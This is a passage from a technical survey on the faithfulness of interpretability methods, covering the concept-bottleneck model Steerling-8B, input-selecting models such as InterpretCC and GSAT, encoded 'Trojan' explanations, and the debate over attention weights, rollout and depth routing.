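The three parts always sum exactly to $h$, whatever the concepts are, because the residual is defined as $h$ minus the concept parts. Suppose a word's score is 5, with 3 from the named concepts, 1.5 from the discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual. If the named concepts had contributed 100 instead, the residual would have contributed −96.5 and the score would still have been 5. The value of the decomposition therefore depends on whether training keeps the residual small and the concept labels accurate.

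### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define a faithful attribution by two conditions, relative to a chosen set of interventions. The first is agreement, which requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in a word's score and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ the change implied by the attribution, then

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$$

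for some tolerance $\xi$. The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions produce. Otherwise a large change in the output may show only that the model has met something unfamiliar.

Under this definition, the B-cos example's contribution of 1.8 for the first feature exactly matches the effect of setting that feature to 0, but its contribution of 0 for the second feature is off by 1.2. Validity is also doubtful for image networks with the six-value encoding, since no real pixel has zeros in all six places.

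In Steerling-8B, a concept's contribution to the output exactly matches the effect of deleting its term if the experimenter holds everything else fixed, including the residual, because the last step is linear. If the experimenter recomputes the residual after the deletion, it absorbs the deleted term and the output doesn't change. The guarantee therefore covers only the first intervention, at the very end of the network.

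Validity is the reason for the model's unusual training. Most language models learn to predict the next word and are never trained on text with a word missing. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. Its training replaces a random share of the words with a special mask token, and the model learns to restore them. Masking a word therefore removes it in a way that the model was trained to handle. Madsen and colleagues use the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which scores the input words. Training includes only the two ends of the line from the mask to the actual word, although they describe the whole line as made up of states that the model was trained on. The points between the ends are blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in a text. Masking a word and rerunning the model would satisfy validity more directly.

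An early failure shows why the condition matters. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal signal several layers before the output. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition, and the text got worse. They concluded that the model had never received such a signal in training. They then trained it to respond to added concept vectors, and a judge model's average rating for how clearly the text expressed the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. This training makes the concepts more useful for controlling the model, but the higher rating is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses them, since the training rewarded the same response that the test measured.

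### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that the concept layer forces every prediction through concepts that people can interpret. The residual is an exception to this. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from the concepts. If the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual contribute $n$, $d$ and $r$ to a word's score, the concepts' share is

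$$\frac{|n| + |d|}{|n| + |d| + |r|}$$

Averaged over held-out text, the share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second stage that improved mathematics and code, and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. The residual therefore accounts for 11 to 15%. The share that bypasses named concepts must be higher, possibly much higher, because the measure also counts discovered concepts.

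Taking absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the named concepts contribute 10, the discovered ones −8 and the residual 1, the concepts make up 95% of the absolute total, but the residual contributes a third of the final score of 3.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This may be partly because training had randomly dropped the residual some of the time. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual from the start, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for a model that had one. They therefore kept the residual.

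To test whether the concept layer makes models weaker, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found no sign that the penalty grows with scale. The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it burdens the smallest models most. The concepts' share also rose with scale, but its limit is unclear. A curve fitted to computing power alone has a ceiling of 100%, while one fitted to model size and training data has a ceiling of 86.4%, slightly below what Steerling-8B reached.

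Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute and differ from Steerling-8B in other ways. The matched pairs of smaller models are therefore better evidence of how much the concept layer lowers performance.

### Concept leakage

A concept's label can be wrong even if its contribution is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but a person who reads "sports" won't know that the model has also used gender. This problem, called concept leakage, arises because the model is trained to predict words and can do so better by encoding extra information in any signal that reaches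 the output.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels for part of the training. They tested the effect of this on a smaller model, using a judge model to rate from 1 to 5 how well the words favoured by each concept matched its label. The rating reached about 3.7 when the correct labels continued to replace half of the activations, but only about 2.6 when the replacement faded out completely. Performance on language tasks was the same in both cases, so these benchmarks can miss a mismatch between a concept's label and what the concept does.

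Steerling-8B used only its own activations by the end of its second training stage, and its rating was 3.77. That is reassuring about the concepts' vectors, but the leak in the "sports" example would not show up in the rating, because the vector could favour words about sport while the strength of the activation varied with gender.

### The network below the concepts

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, the objection is wrong about the last step, where changing any concept's term changes the score if the rest stays fixed. The objection is stronger for the network as a whole, because the 32 layers below the concept layer form an ordinary transformer that computes $h$ before it is split into concepts.

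If the model is about to write "Paris", a concept for French cities may be active because the lower layers have already determined the answer. The exact sum would look the same whether the concept helped produce the answer or only described it. Neural-backed decision trees have the same limitation, since their readable decisions also come after most of the computation.

Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. Their guarantee covers particular attributions, and they would still need a method to trace the concepts through the lower layers to the input. *FaCT* goes further by using B-cos layers for its lower layers, so each concept can be traced back to pixels by an exact sum. But that sum holds the cosines fixed, so a pixel can get no credit for a concept even if changing the pixel would weaken or remove that concept.

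## Models that select their inputs before predicting

Steerling-8B's readable step comes at the end, after most of the computation, while other models have one near the beginning. In these models, a selector network processes the whole input and picks some of its words, features or graph edges. A predictor network then produces the answer from that selection alone. The user receives the selection as the explanation.

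Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write this design as

$$h = m_s(x), \qquad m(x) = m_p(h \odot x)$$

where $m_s$ is the selector, $m_p$ is the predictor, and $h$ is a mask with a 1 for each selected item and a 0 for every other. The zeros give the design its guarantee, which is that an unselected word cannot reach the predictor directly. But $x$ also enters the formula through $h$, so an unselected word can still change the output by changing the selection. The mask is a set of gates, and it records which gates were open but not what opened them.

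### InterpretCC

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues designed InterpretCC for data whose features are meaningful to users (*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, 2025). One of their tasks is to predict whether a student will pass an online course from 45 measures of behaviour, such as clicks on videos, taken weekly over the first 40% of the course.

In feature gating, a discriminator network scores every feature. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and approximates a yes-or-no choice smoothly, so that gradients can train the discriminator. The model keeps the features whose result exceeds a threshold, and a second network makes the prediction from those. The number of features kept can differ from student to student.

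In the version called group routing, people sort the features into $K$ groups beforehand, and each group has its own expert $f_i$. The output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} G(x)_i\, f_i\big(M_G(x)_i\big)$$

where $M_G(x)_i$ contains only the features of group $i$, and $G(x)_i$ is the weight that the discriminator gives the group. All weights are above zero during training, but at inference a threshold sets the small ones to zero. Unlike the experts in language models, each expert here can read only a known part of the input, so the name of its group correctly describes what it reads. For the courses, Swamy and colleagues took the groups from ten published papers, from behavioural patterns such as effort and regularity, or from GPT-4. For texts, they assigned each word to one of the ten main classes that libraries use to shelve books.

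*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) stated in its preprint that the design makes it possible to say an entry received its label "because and only because" it belonged to certain categories. The published version gives a different example, about a student's regularity and video watching, and adds that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". Both statements are too strong, because the discriminator takes every feature as input. Suppose that the expert for regularity always outputs "pass" and the expert for video watching always outputs "fail". A discriminator could then send students with good quiz scores to the first expert and everyone else to the second. The explanation would mention only regularity or video watching, even though quiz scores determined the prediction. The design does guarantee that the experts received no features other than those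 the explanation mentions.

Swamy and colleagues say that the discriminator is a black box by design. In their view, users want to know which features the prediction used, and the reasons for selecting those features are not directly actionable. But if a student's quiz scores determined the selection, the student would probably find that useful to know.

The table compares both versions with an ordinary network. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The figures for the four courses are balanced accuracy, which gives passing and failing students equal weight.

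| Task | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course DSP | 82.8% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Course Geo | 73.0% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Course HWTS | 73.9% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| Course VA | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews | 91.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| Synthetic data | 86.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

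Selecting inputs lowers accuracy only slightly on most of these tasks, but feature gating clearly loses more on breast cancer. The group routing figures are somewhat high because Swamy and colleagues report the best of the three groupings for each course. Using the same grouping for all four courses gives an average between 75.6% and 78.1%, depending on the grouping, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. The reported spread between runs for feature gating on the courses is also suspiciously small, at 0.01 to 0.04 points, while every other model varies by at least half a point. These values may be on a different scale, and the claim of significant gains on two of the courses depends on them.

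The share of inputs selected varies by task. Feature gating used about 10% of the features for students but about 60% of the words in film reviews, which averaged seven words.

In the user study, 56 teachers saw predictions for four students with explanations from four models, and rated them from 1 to 5. Feature gating scored 3.78 overall, group routing 3.41, and the two rival interpretable networks 3.38 and 3.20. Group routing had the lowest rating for completeness. The teachers could not tell from the short texts and charts whether an unselected feature had determined the selection, so their ratings are evidence of usefulness and plausibility. Swamy and colleagues list InterpretCC's faithfulness as "always 100", based on their view of the design rather than a measurement.

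### Rationales for texts and subgraphs for molecules

Researchers first built many of these models for text, and call the selected words a rationale. Lei and colleagues (2016) trained the yes-or-no selection by estimating the gradient from randomly sampled selections, and Bastings and colleagues (2019) replaced this estimate with a smoother approximation. Both methods train the selector and predictor together, while FRESH, by Jain and colleagues (2020), trains them one after the other. Its selector turns importance scores into a mask, and a new predictor then learns from the selected text.

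GSAT, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the idea to graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network updates each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. GSAT's selector gives each edge $e$ a probability $p_e$ of being kept. As Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, describe it, the training loss adds a penalty for departing from a fixed probability $r$:

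$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \beta \sum_e \Big[p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\Big]$$

An edge whose probability equals $r$ adds no penalty. With $r = 0.5$, keeping an edge with certainty adds a penalty of 0.69, so training favors a firm selection only when it improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on every dataset with the underlying network they chose.

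GSAT doesn't fully provide the guarantee, because its scores are soft and low-scoring edges still carry some signal. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) reports such leaks in six popular designs and tests ways to close them. Making GSAT's final step pool only the selected part of the graph raised its score on the paper's 100-point measure of faithfulness from 27 to 33 for a dataset of molecules, but left it at 35 for a synthetic one. Forcing unselected edges to exactly zero lowered GSAT's accuracy on another synthetic dataset from 92% to 53%, apparently because exact zeros are hard to train with. The same change helped another model, RAGE, whose faithfulness score rose from 33 to 46 on two datasets with no loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that closing leaks isn't enough, because changing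 the unselected part can still make the selector pick something else.

### When the selection carries the answer

Suppose a film review reads "Slow at first, but the ending is superb." The selector processes the whole review, classifies it as positive, and passes on only the comma. For a negative review, it passes on only the full stop. The predictor then needs just two rules, one for each punctuation mark, for the system to be as accurate as the selector.

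The explanation is exact, because the predictor received only the comma, but it is useless. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" moves the selection to the full stop and flips the output, yet neither explanation contains the word that mattered. Rerunning the model on the selection alone, as in the sufficiency scores that Shanklin and colleagues describe, wouldn't expose the problem, because a selector that receives only a comma can pick only that comma, so the output stays the same.

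Jacovi and Goldberg, who give commas and periods as an example, call this a Trojan explanation: it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that training can favour such codes. When a selector and predictor learn together, the objective is typically to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid \text{selected features}) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

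where the penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. The selector does the classifying, and the position of the selected feature tells the predictor the class. No honest explanation that needs several words can compete, because it pays a larger penalty for the same accuracy. Pressure toward short explanations, which designers add to make them readable, therefore favours the code.

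In one demonstration, L2X, an earlier method of this kind, correctly classified 96.0% of images of handwritten digits when allowed to select only one of each image's 784 pixels. The choice of pixel position can convey 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

Jethani and colleagues also proved that the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. The selector can use the blood test to choose between the scan and the X-ray, and the predictor can infer from that choice which rule to apply, so the blood test never appears in the explanation. Attribution with fixed gates omits the same kind of feature, but here the training objective rewards the omission.

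### How often it happens

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in trained text models by having a separate classifier predict the model's decision from the mask alone. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier reached 69.1% for Lei and colleagues' model and 54.2% for FRESH. On news with four topics, where guessing gives 25%, it reached 41.4% and 35.4% respectively. The length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also predicted the decisions better than the same statistics for the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg say these results don't prove that the predictors use the signal. A mask could correlate with the decision without being a code, for instance if reviewers tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

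*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that GSAT and four similar graph neural networks can reach the best possible accuracy while selecting nodes that occur in every graph and carry no information about the class. In its example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector picks the violet node for positive graphs and the green node for the rest.

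Researchers first planted explanations by training models to select specified nodes. In one dataset, each sentence from a film review had an added comma and full stop. GSAT learned to select this punctuation almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.6%. A company could use the same procedure to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as gender.

Useless selections also appeared under ordinary training. A model called SMGNN classified images of digits with 86.8% accuracy while selecting the background. Another model, DIR, was limited to selecting 10% of each sentence. It selected punctuation and common function words and classified 82.5% of the sentences correctly. But SMGNN selected emotional words in the sentences, and GSAT selected the digits in the images, so joint training can produce codes but doesn't always do so. GSAT avoided the problem in the sentences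 by selecting every word, so its selections didn't explain its predictions.

### What readers take a selection to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people interpret highlighted text either as a summary, chosen without an answer in mind, from which the model then made its prediction, or as evidence for a prediction it had already made. If the selector learns from the prediction task, neither interpretation is guaranteed to be correct, because the selector may in effect decide the answer before it selects any text.

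The selected words can look sensible and still mislead people. In one invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. The selector passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". A reader would conclude that the model had put too much weight on one unhappy word, and would miss the bias.

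A selection can also be too small even when it contains no code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest subgraph sufficient for a class can score zero on a faithfulness measure that also depends on whether the selection is necessary. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive prediction, removing the selected one doesn't change the prediction.

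### Defences

Limiting what the selector can pick does not rule out codes. A penalty on length favours them, and coarse groups still leave room for them. Ten groups allow 1,023 non-empty selections, while a code for a pass-or-fail decision needs only two. Training the selector and predictor separately seems to reduce the problem. FRESH's masks were less predictive than those of Lei and colleagues' model on four of the five datasets with results for both, though still better than chance.

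Jethani and colleagues proposed a stronger separation, called REAL-X. Its predictor learns from random selections, in which each feature has an even chance of appearing, so it never has an opportunity to learn a code. The selector then learns to pick features from which this predictor can find the answer. They also train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, in the same way, to test selections made by any method. The table gives the results for handwritten digits:

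| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The single pixels that L2X selects are almost useless to a predictor that can't decode them. Jethani and colleagues found that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, and they attribute its result to this instead. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a selector is using a code. EVAL-X was also trained on selections that averaged 392 pixels, so very small selections are unlike its typical training data. That hardly matters for L2X, since nobody could recognise a digit from one pixel, but it could lower the scores of small selections that don't contain a code.

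REAL-X also recovers the features that determine which other features matter. On three synthetic datasets with one such feature, REAL-X selected it every time, while three jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. A predictor that can't infer the label from which features were selected needs this feature to determine which rule applies. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up about 11% of its selection on one dataset, compared with 1% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time, which is evidence that its selections are plausible.

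REAL-X doesn't solve the problem in the "Iran" example. A separately trained predictor would also classify "disappointed" as negative, so the selector could still infer the label from one word and pass a different one to the predictor.

Azzolin and colleagues' test, EST, addresses this by rerunning the whole model, including the selector, on altered versions of a graph. Each version keeps the selected part and a different portion of the rest, and EST rejects the explanation if any rerun changes the answer. In the example with coloured nodes, deleting everything except the green node wouldn't change the answer, because a graph with no red or blue nodes also counts as negative, but deleting only the red nodes would change it. With 50 reruns per graph, EST rejected about half of the planted explanations in the coloured-node dataset, 49% to 62% in the sentences, and at least 94% in the molecules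 and digits. It can reject a good explanation if the partial graphs are too unlike the training data, and it can't detect irrelevant items in a selection that also contains the relevant ones.

Tai and colleagues use a cheaper check, running the model a second time on its own selection. Edges whose scores change by $\Delta$ lose weight according to

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

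where $m$ is the first score and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, below a stable edge at 0.7. The corrected scores match the known explanations in benchmark datasets better, for about 5% more computation. But a code can be perfectly stable, as the comma is, so this check removes noise and gives no protection against codes.

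Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal reverses the order of the steps. The predictor first predicts from the full text, and the selector then looks for words from which the same predictor gives the same prediction. The selection can't cause the prediction or lower the accuracy, and the selected words are certain to support the answer. However, the explanation now comes from a post hoc search for a sufficient part of the input, and as with the searches for critical paths, the model may not have relied on the part that is found.

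## Attention and depth routing: large weights and large effects

A selector either passes a word on or blocks it, whereas attention gives every word a weight and blends information from the words in those proportions. The weights are a routing trace between positions in a text, and researchers often display them as a heat map over the words. Such a map explains a prediction only if the words with large weights also have large effects on it.

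### The 2019 dispute

The dispute began with models simpler than today's transformers. A recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word, which can carry information from the whole text. An attention layer then gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$ and computes

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^\top h_t\Big), \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of learned weights. The terms of the sum are an exact decomposition of the score inside the sigmoid.

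Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, with attention held fixed, and the change in output after deleting the word. For IMDB film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with the effect of deletion. For messages about hockey or baseball, both correlations were below 0.15.

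They also changed only the attention weights in the trained models. In one negative review, the model put a large weight on "waste", but a different set of weights that highlighted "was" produced the same output of 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, a systematic search found very different weights that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. The clearest exception was medical records that the model classified as diabetic, where a few words were decisive and changing the weights did change the output.

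An invented three-word review shows how this can happen. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the review's sentiment across all three vectors, so that $\theta^\top h_t$ is −4.0, −4.2 and −3.9. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 0.018. Swapping the first two weights only lowers it to 0.016, because a weighted average of similar numbers hardly depends on the weights. If each vector described only its own word, the three values might be −6, 0 and 0.5, and the same swap would raise the output from 0.009 to 0.37. Jain and Wallace's results fit this account. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and the gradient on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

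In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the experiment put too few constraints on the alternative weights. A trained component computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any actual model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

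Their own test trains a complete second model to match the predictions $\hat y_b$ of the original while moving its attention weights $\alpha_a$ away from the original weights $\alpha_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, and KL measures the difference between the attention weights. One set of parameters now has to work for every text. Models that meet this requirement can still make similar predictions with different attention weights, but on most datasets the weights could not move as far from the original as the earlier search had suggested without changing the predictions. On IMDB, one model matched the original's accuracy with an average divergence of 0.41 between the two sets of attention weights, out of a maximum of 0.69.

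Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones. They trained a simpler model that processes each word without its context, and supplied the attention weights from outside. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 1. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
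|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights point to informative words, and the alternative weights usually don't. This is weaker evidence about what the original model relied on, because its recurrent network had processed the whole text before setting the weights. The weights may therefore encode some of the network's conclusion, which the simple model can then use.

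Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the recurrent model with equal attention weights for all words, and its F1 score on IMDB was 0.879, compared with 0.902 for learned attention. On two sets of news texts, the difference was less than 0.01. If a model does almost as well without learned attention, the learned attention weights are unlikely to explain much.

The two groups partly tested different things. Changing the weights of a finished model measures their effect in that model, and Jain and Wallace showed that this effect is often small. The altered heat map is still a worse record of the forward pass, because the model computed only the original weights. Training a second model shows how far the task determines the weights, but gives little evidence about the route the first model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results should make anyone cautious about looking for the one faithful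 explanation in attention weights.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four language models. The weight on these tokens rose by 16 to 24% when they checked it at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama seemed to get worse, and the fourth model had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter through the information in their internal states, not through the attention they receive. However, the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where they did not verify the extra weight.

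### Following attention through several layers

In a transformer, a weight in an upper layer refers to a position whose vector already mixes information from many words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer $l$, it averages the attention matrix $W_l$ over the heads and mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of each vector that bypasses attention. It then multiplies the layers together:

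$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the prediction. The last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had one of 0.71. But the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, which means that much of rollout's advantage comes from connecting the upper layers to the input words. For a language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

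Attention rollout multiplies exact attention matrices, but their product only approximates the computation. Rollout leaves out the MLPs and the vectors that attention copies, and it assumes that half of every signal bypasses attention. Abnar and Zuidema call it a post hoc method and warn about its simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise interprets the result as propagation under the rollout approximation, not as the actual evolution of the model's internal states.

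Rollout can also assign weight to connections that the model has blocked. If the third word attends only to the second in layer 2, and the second attends only to the first in layer 1, rollout gives the connection from the third word to the first a weight of 0.25, even if the third never attends to the first directly.

Chen and Nordling (2026) measured this in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, using a model that estimates heart rate from face videos. Each layer keeps only the 40 highest-scoring regions for each query and sets the other attention weights to zero. Rollout gave a positive weight to every pair of positions that at least one layer had blocked, and these pairs received about 48% of the weight between different positions. Chen and Nordling call this multi-hop leakage.

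The figure probably overstates the leak because it includes any pair blocked in at least one of the six layers, even if other layers connected the pair directly. The layers blocked about 4,200 connections in total, so at most about 700 of the 4,032 pairs can have been blocked in all six. Information can also pass between a blocked pair indirectly, for example from the first word to the third through the second. Chen and Nordling found that rollout and raw attention had the same median faithfulness score, 0.85 out of 1, when they masked parts of the video and measured the change in output. The leak matters most to someone who uses a rollout map to check which connections the model allowed.

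Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found a more favourable result for rollout in networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. In the deletion test, where lower is better, rollout on a vision transformer scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM on three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. But the two methods were tested on different networks, and the order reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero. RISE, which reruns a network on randomly masked images and needs no access to its internals, scored about 0.1 on all four networks.

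### A routing graph from one forward pass

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, keep separate connections instead of multiplying whole layers, then test them by intervention. Each connection, or edge, links a position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ through one attention head. Its score is

$$s = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $\lVert v_j\rVert$ is the length of the vector that the head copies from position $j$. A large weight on a tiny vector therefore gets a low score. Starting at the position where the model gives its answer, the method keeps the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges. It repeats this for the positions those edges came from, going back four steps. It excludes the first token, which often receives a lot of attention whatever it contains.

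Manvi and Tajreen then set the selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining ones, and compared the damage with the effect of removing ten random sets, each with the same number of edges. They used 100 prompts for each of two tasks. The first required the model to continue a repeated pattern, such as "The cat sat. The cat". The second used sentences like those in the RelP test, where the model has to choose the correct name from two. The table shows how far the correct word's score fell in the first task and how far the correct name's lead over the other name fell in the second. A failure is a prompt on which removing the selected edges did no more damage than removing the random ones.

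| Task | Model | Edges removed | Selected edges | Random edges | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| | GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| | GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The selected edges clearly matter, and finding them takes one forward pass, compared with 145 to test every head in GPT-2 Small separately. But random edges are a weak comparison, because most edges in a transformer carry very little attention and removing a random set therefore removes much less of it than removing the selected set. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of the gap reflects the amount of attention removed rather than the choice of route, but they did not measure how much. A stricter control would remove other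 edges with the same total weight.

The method fails when it follows a high-scoring distractor or when the relevant path is longer than four steps. Keeping five edges per step was unreliable, and using only the late layers failed on the pattern task. The graph often contained the heads earlier research had identified for that task, but only occasionally included some of the later ones. Scoring edges by attention weight alone worked nearly as well, so on these tasks the weights help predict where an intervention will have an effect.

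### Routing between layers

Transformers also combine information across depth. In the usual design, the input to each attention or MLP sublayer is the initial representation of the word, called the embedding, plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers, each with a weight of one. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced this fixed sum with a learned mix:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l^\top \mathrm{norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(w_l^\top \mathrm{norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

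Here $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier sublayers, and $w_l$ is a learned vector for sublayer $l$. The normalization stops a source from getting a large weight just because its vector is long. The weights sum to one, vary with the input, and can be read from the forward pass.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the block version adds up the outputs within each block of layers. It then mixes the block totals, the embedding and the current block's running total. The mixing is meant to improve training. The Kimi Team estimates that the block version matches an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that also uses the block version.

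The small language model that Javadov studied uses the block version and has 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and eight blocks. Removing a group of sources $F$ and rescaling the rest changes the weights to

$$\tilde\alpha_s = \frac{m_s\,\alpha_s}{\sum_{s'} m_{s'}\,\alpha_{s'}}, \qquad m_s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \in F \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The groups are the embedding, the current unfinished block, the block completed just before it, and all older blocks. The task has 200 prompts. Each prompt lists two to four names, gives each name a value such as a colour or a shape, and asks for the value of one name. The model chooses among four answers, and the wrong ones come from the same prompt where possible.

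The control was an ordinary model of the same size that Javadov ran through the new architecture's code. Its depth weights follow a fixed rule. With $S$ sources, the current block gets

$$\frac{e^3}{S - 1 + e^3}$$

and the others share the rest equally. The rule predicts an average weight of 0.840 for the current block, and Javadov measured 0.840. These weights are exact and one of them has a large effect, since removing the current block lowered accuracy from 0.560 to 0.305. But they would be the same for any prompt, so they contain no information about how the model handled a particular one.

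The model trained with depth routing behaved differently. The table lists the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer after removing a source from one type of sublayer.

| Source | Weight in attention | Cost | Weight in MLPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
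| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

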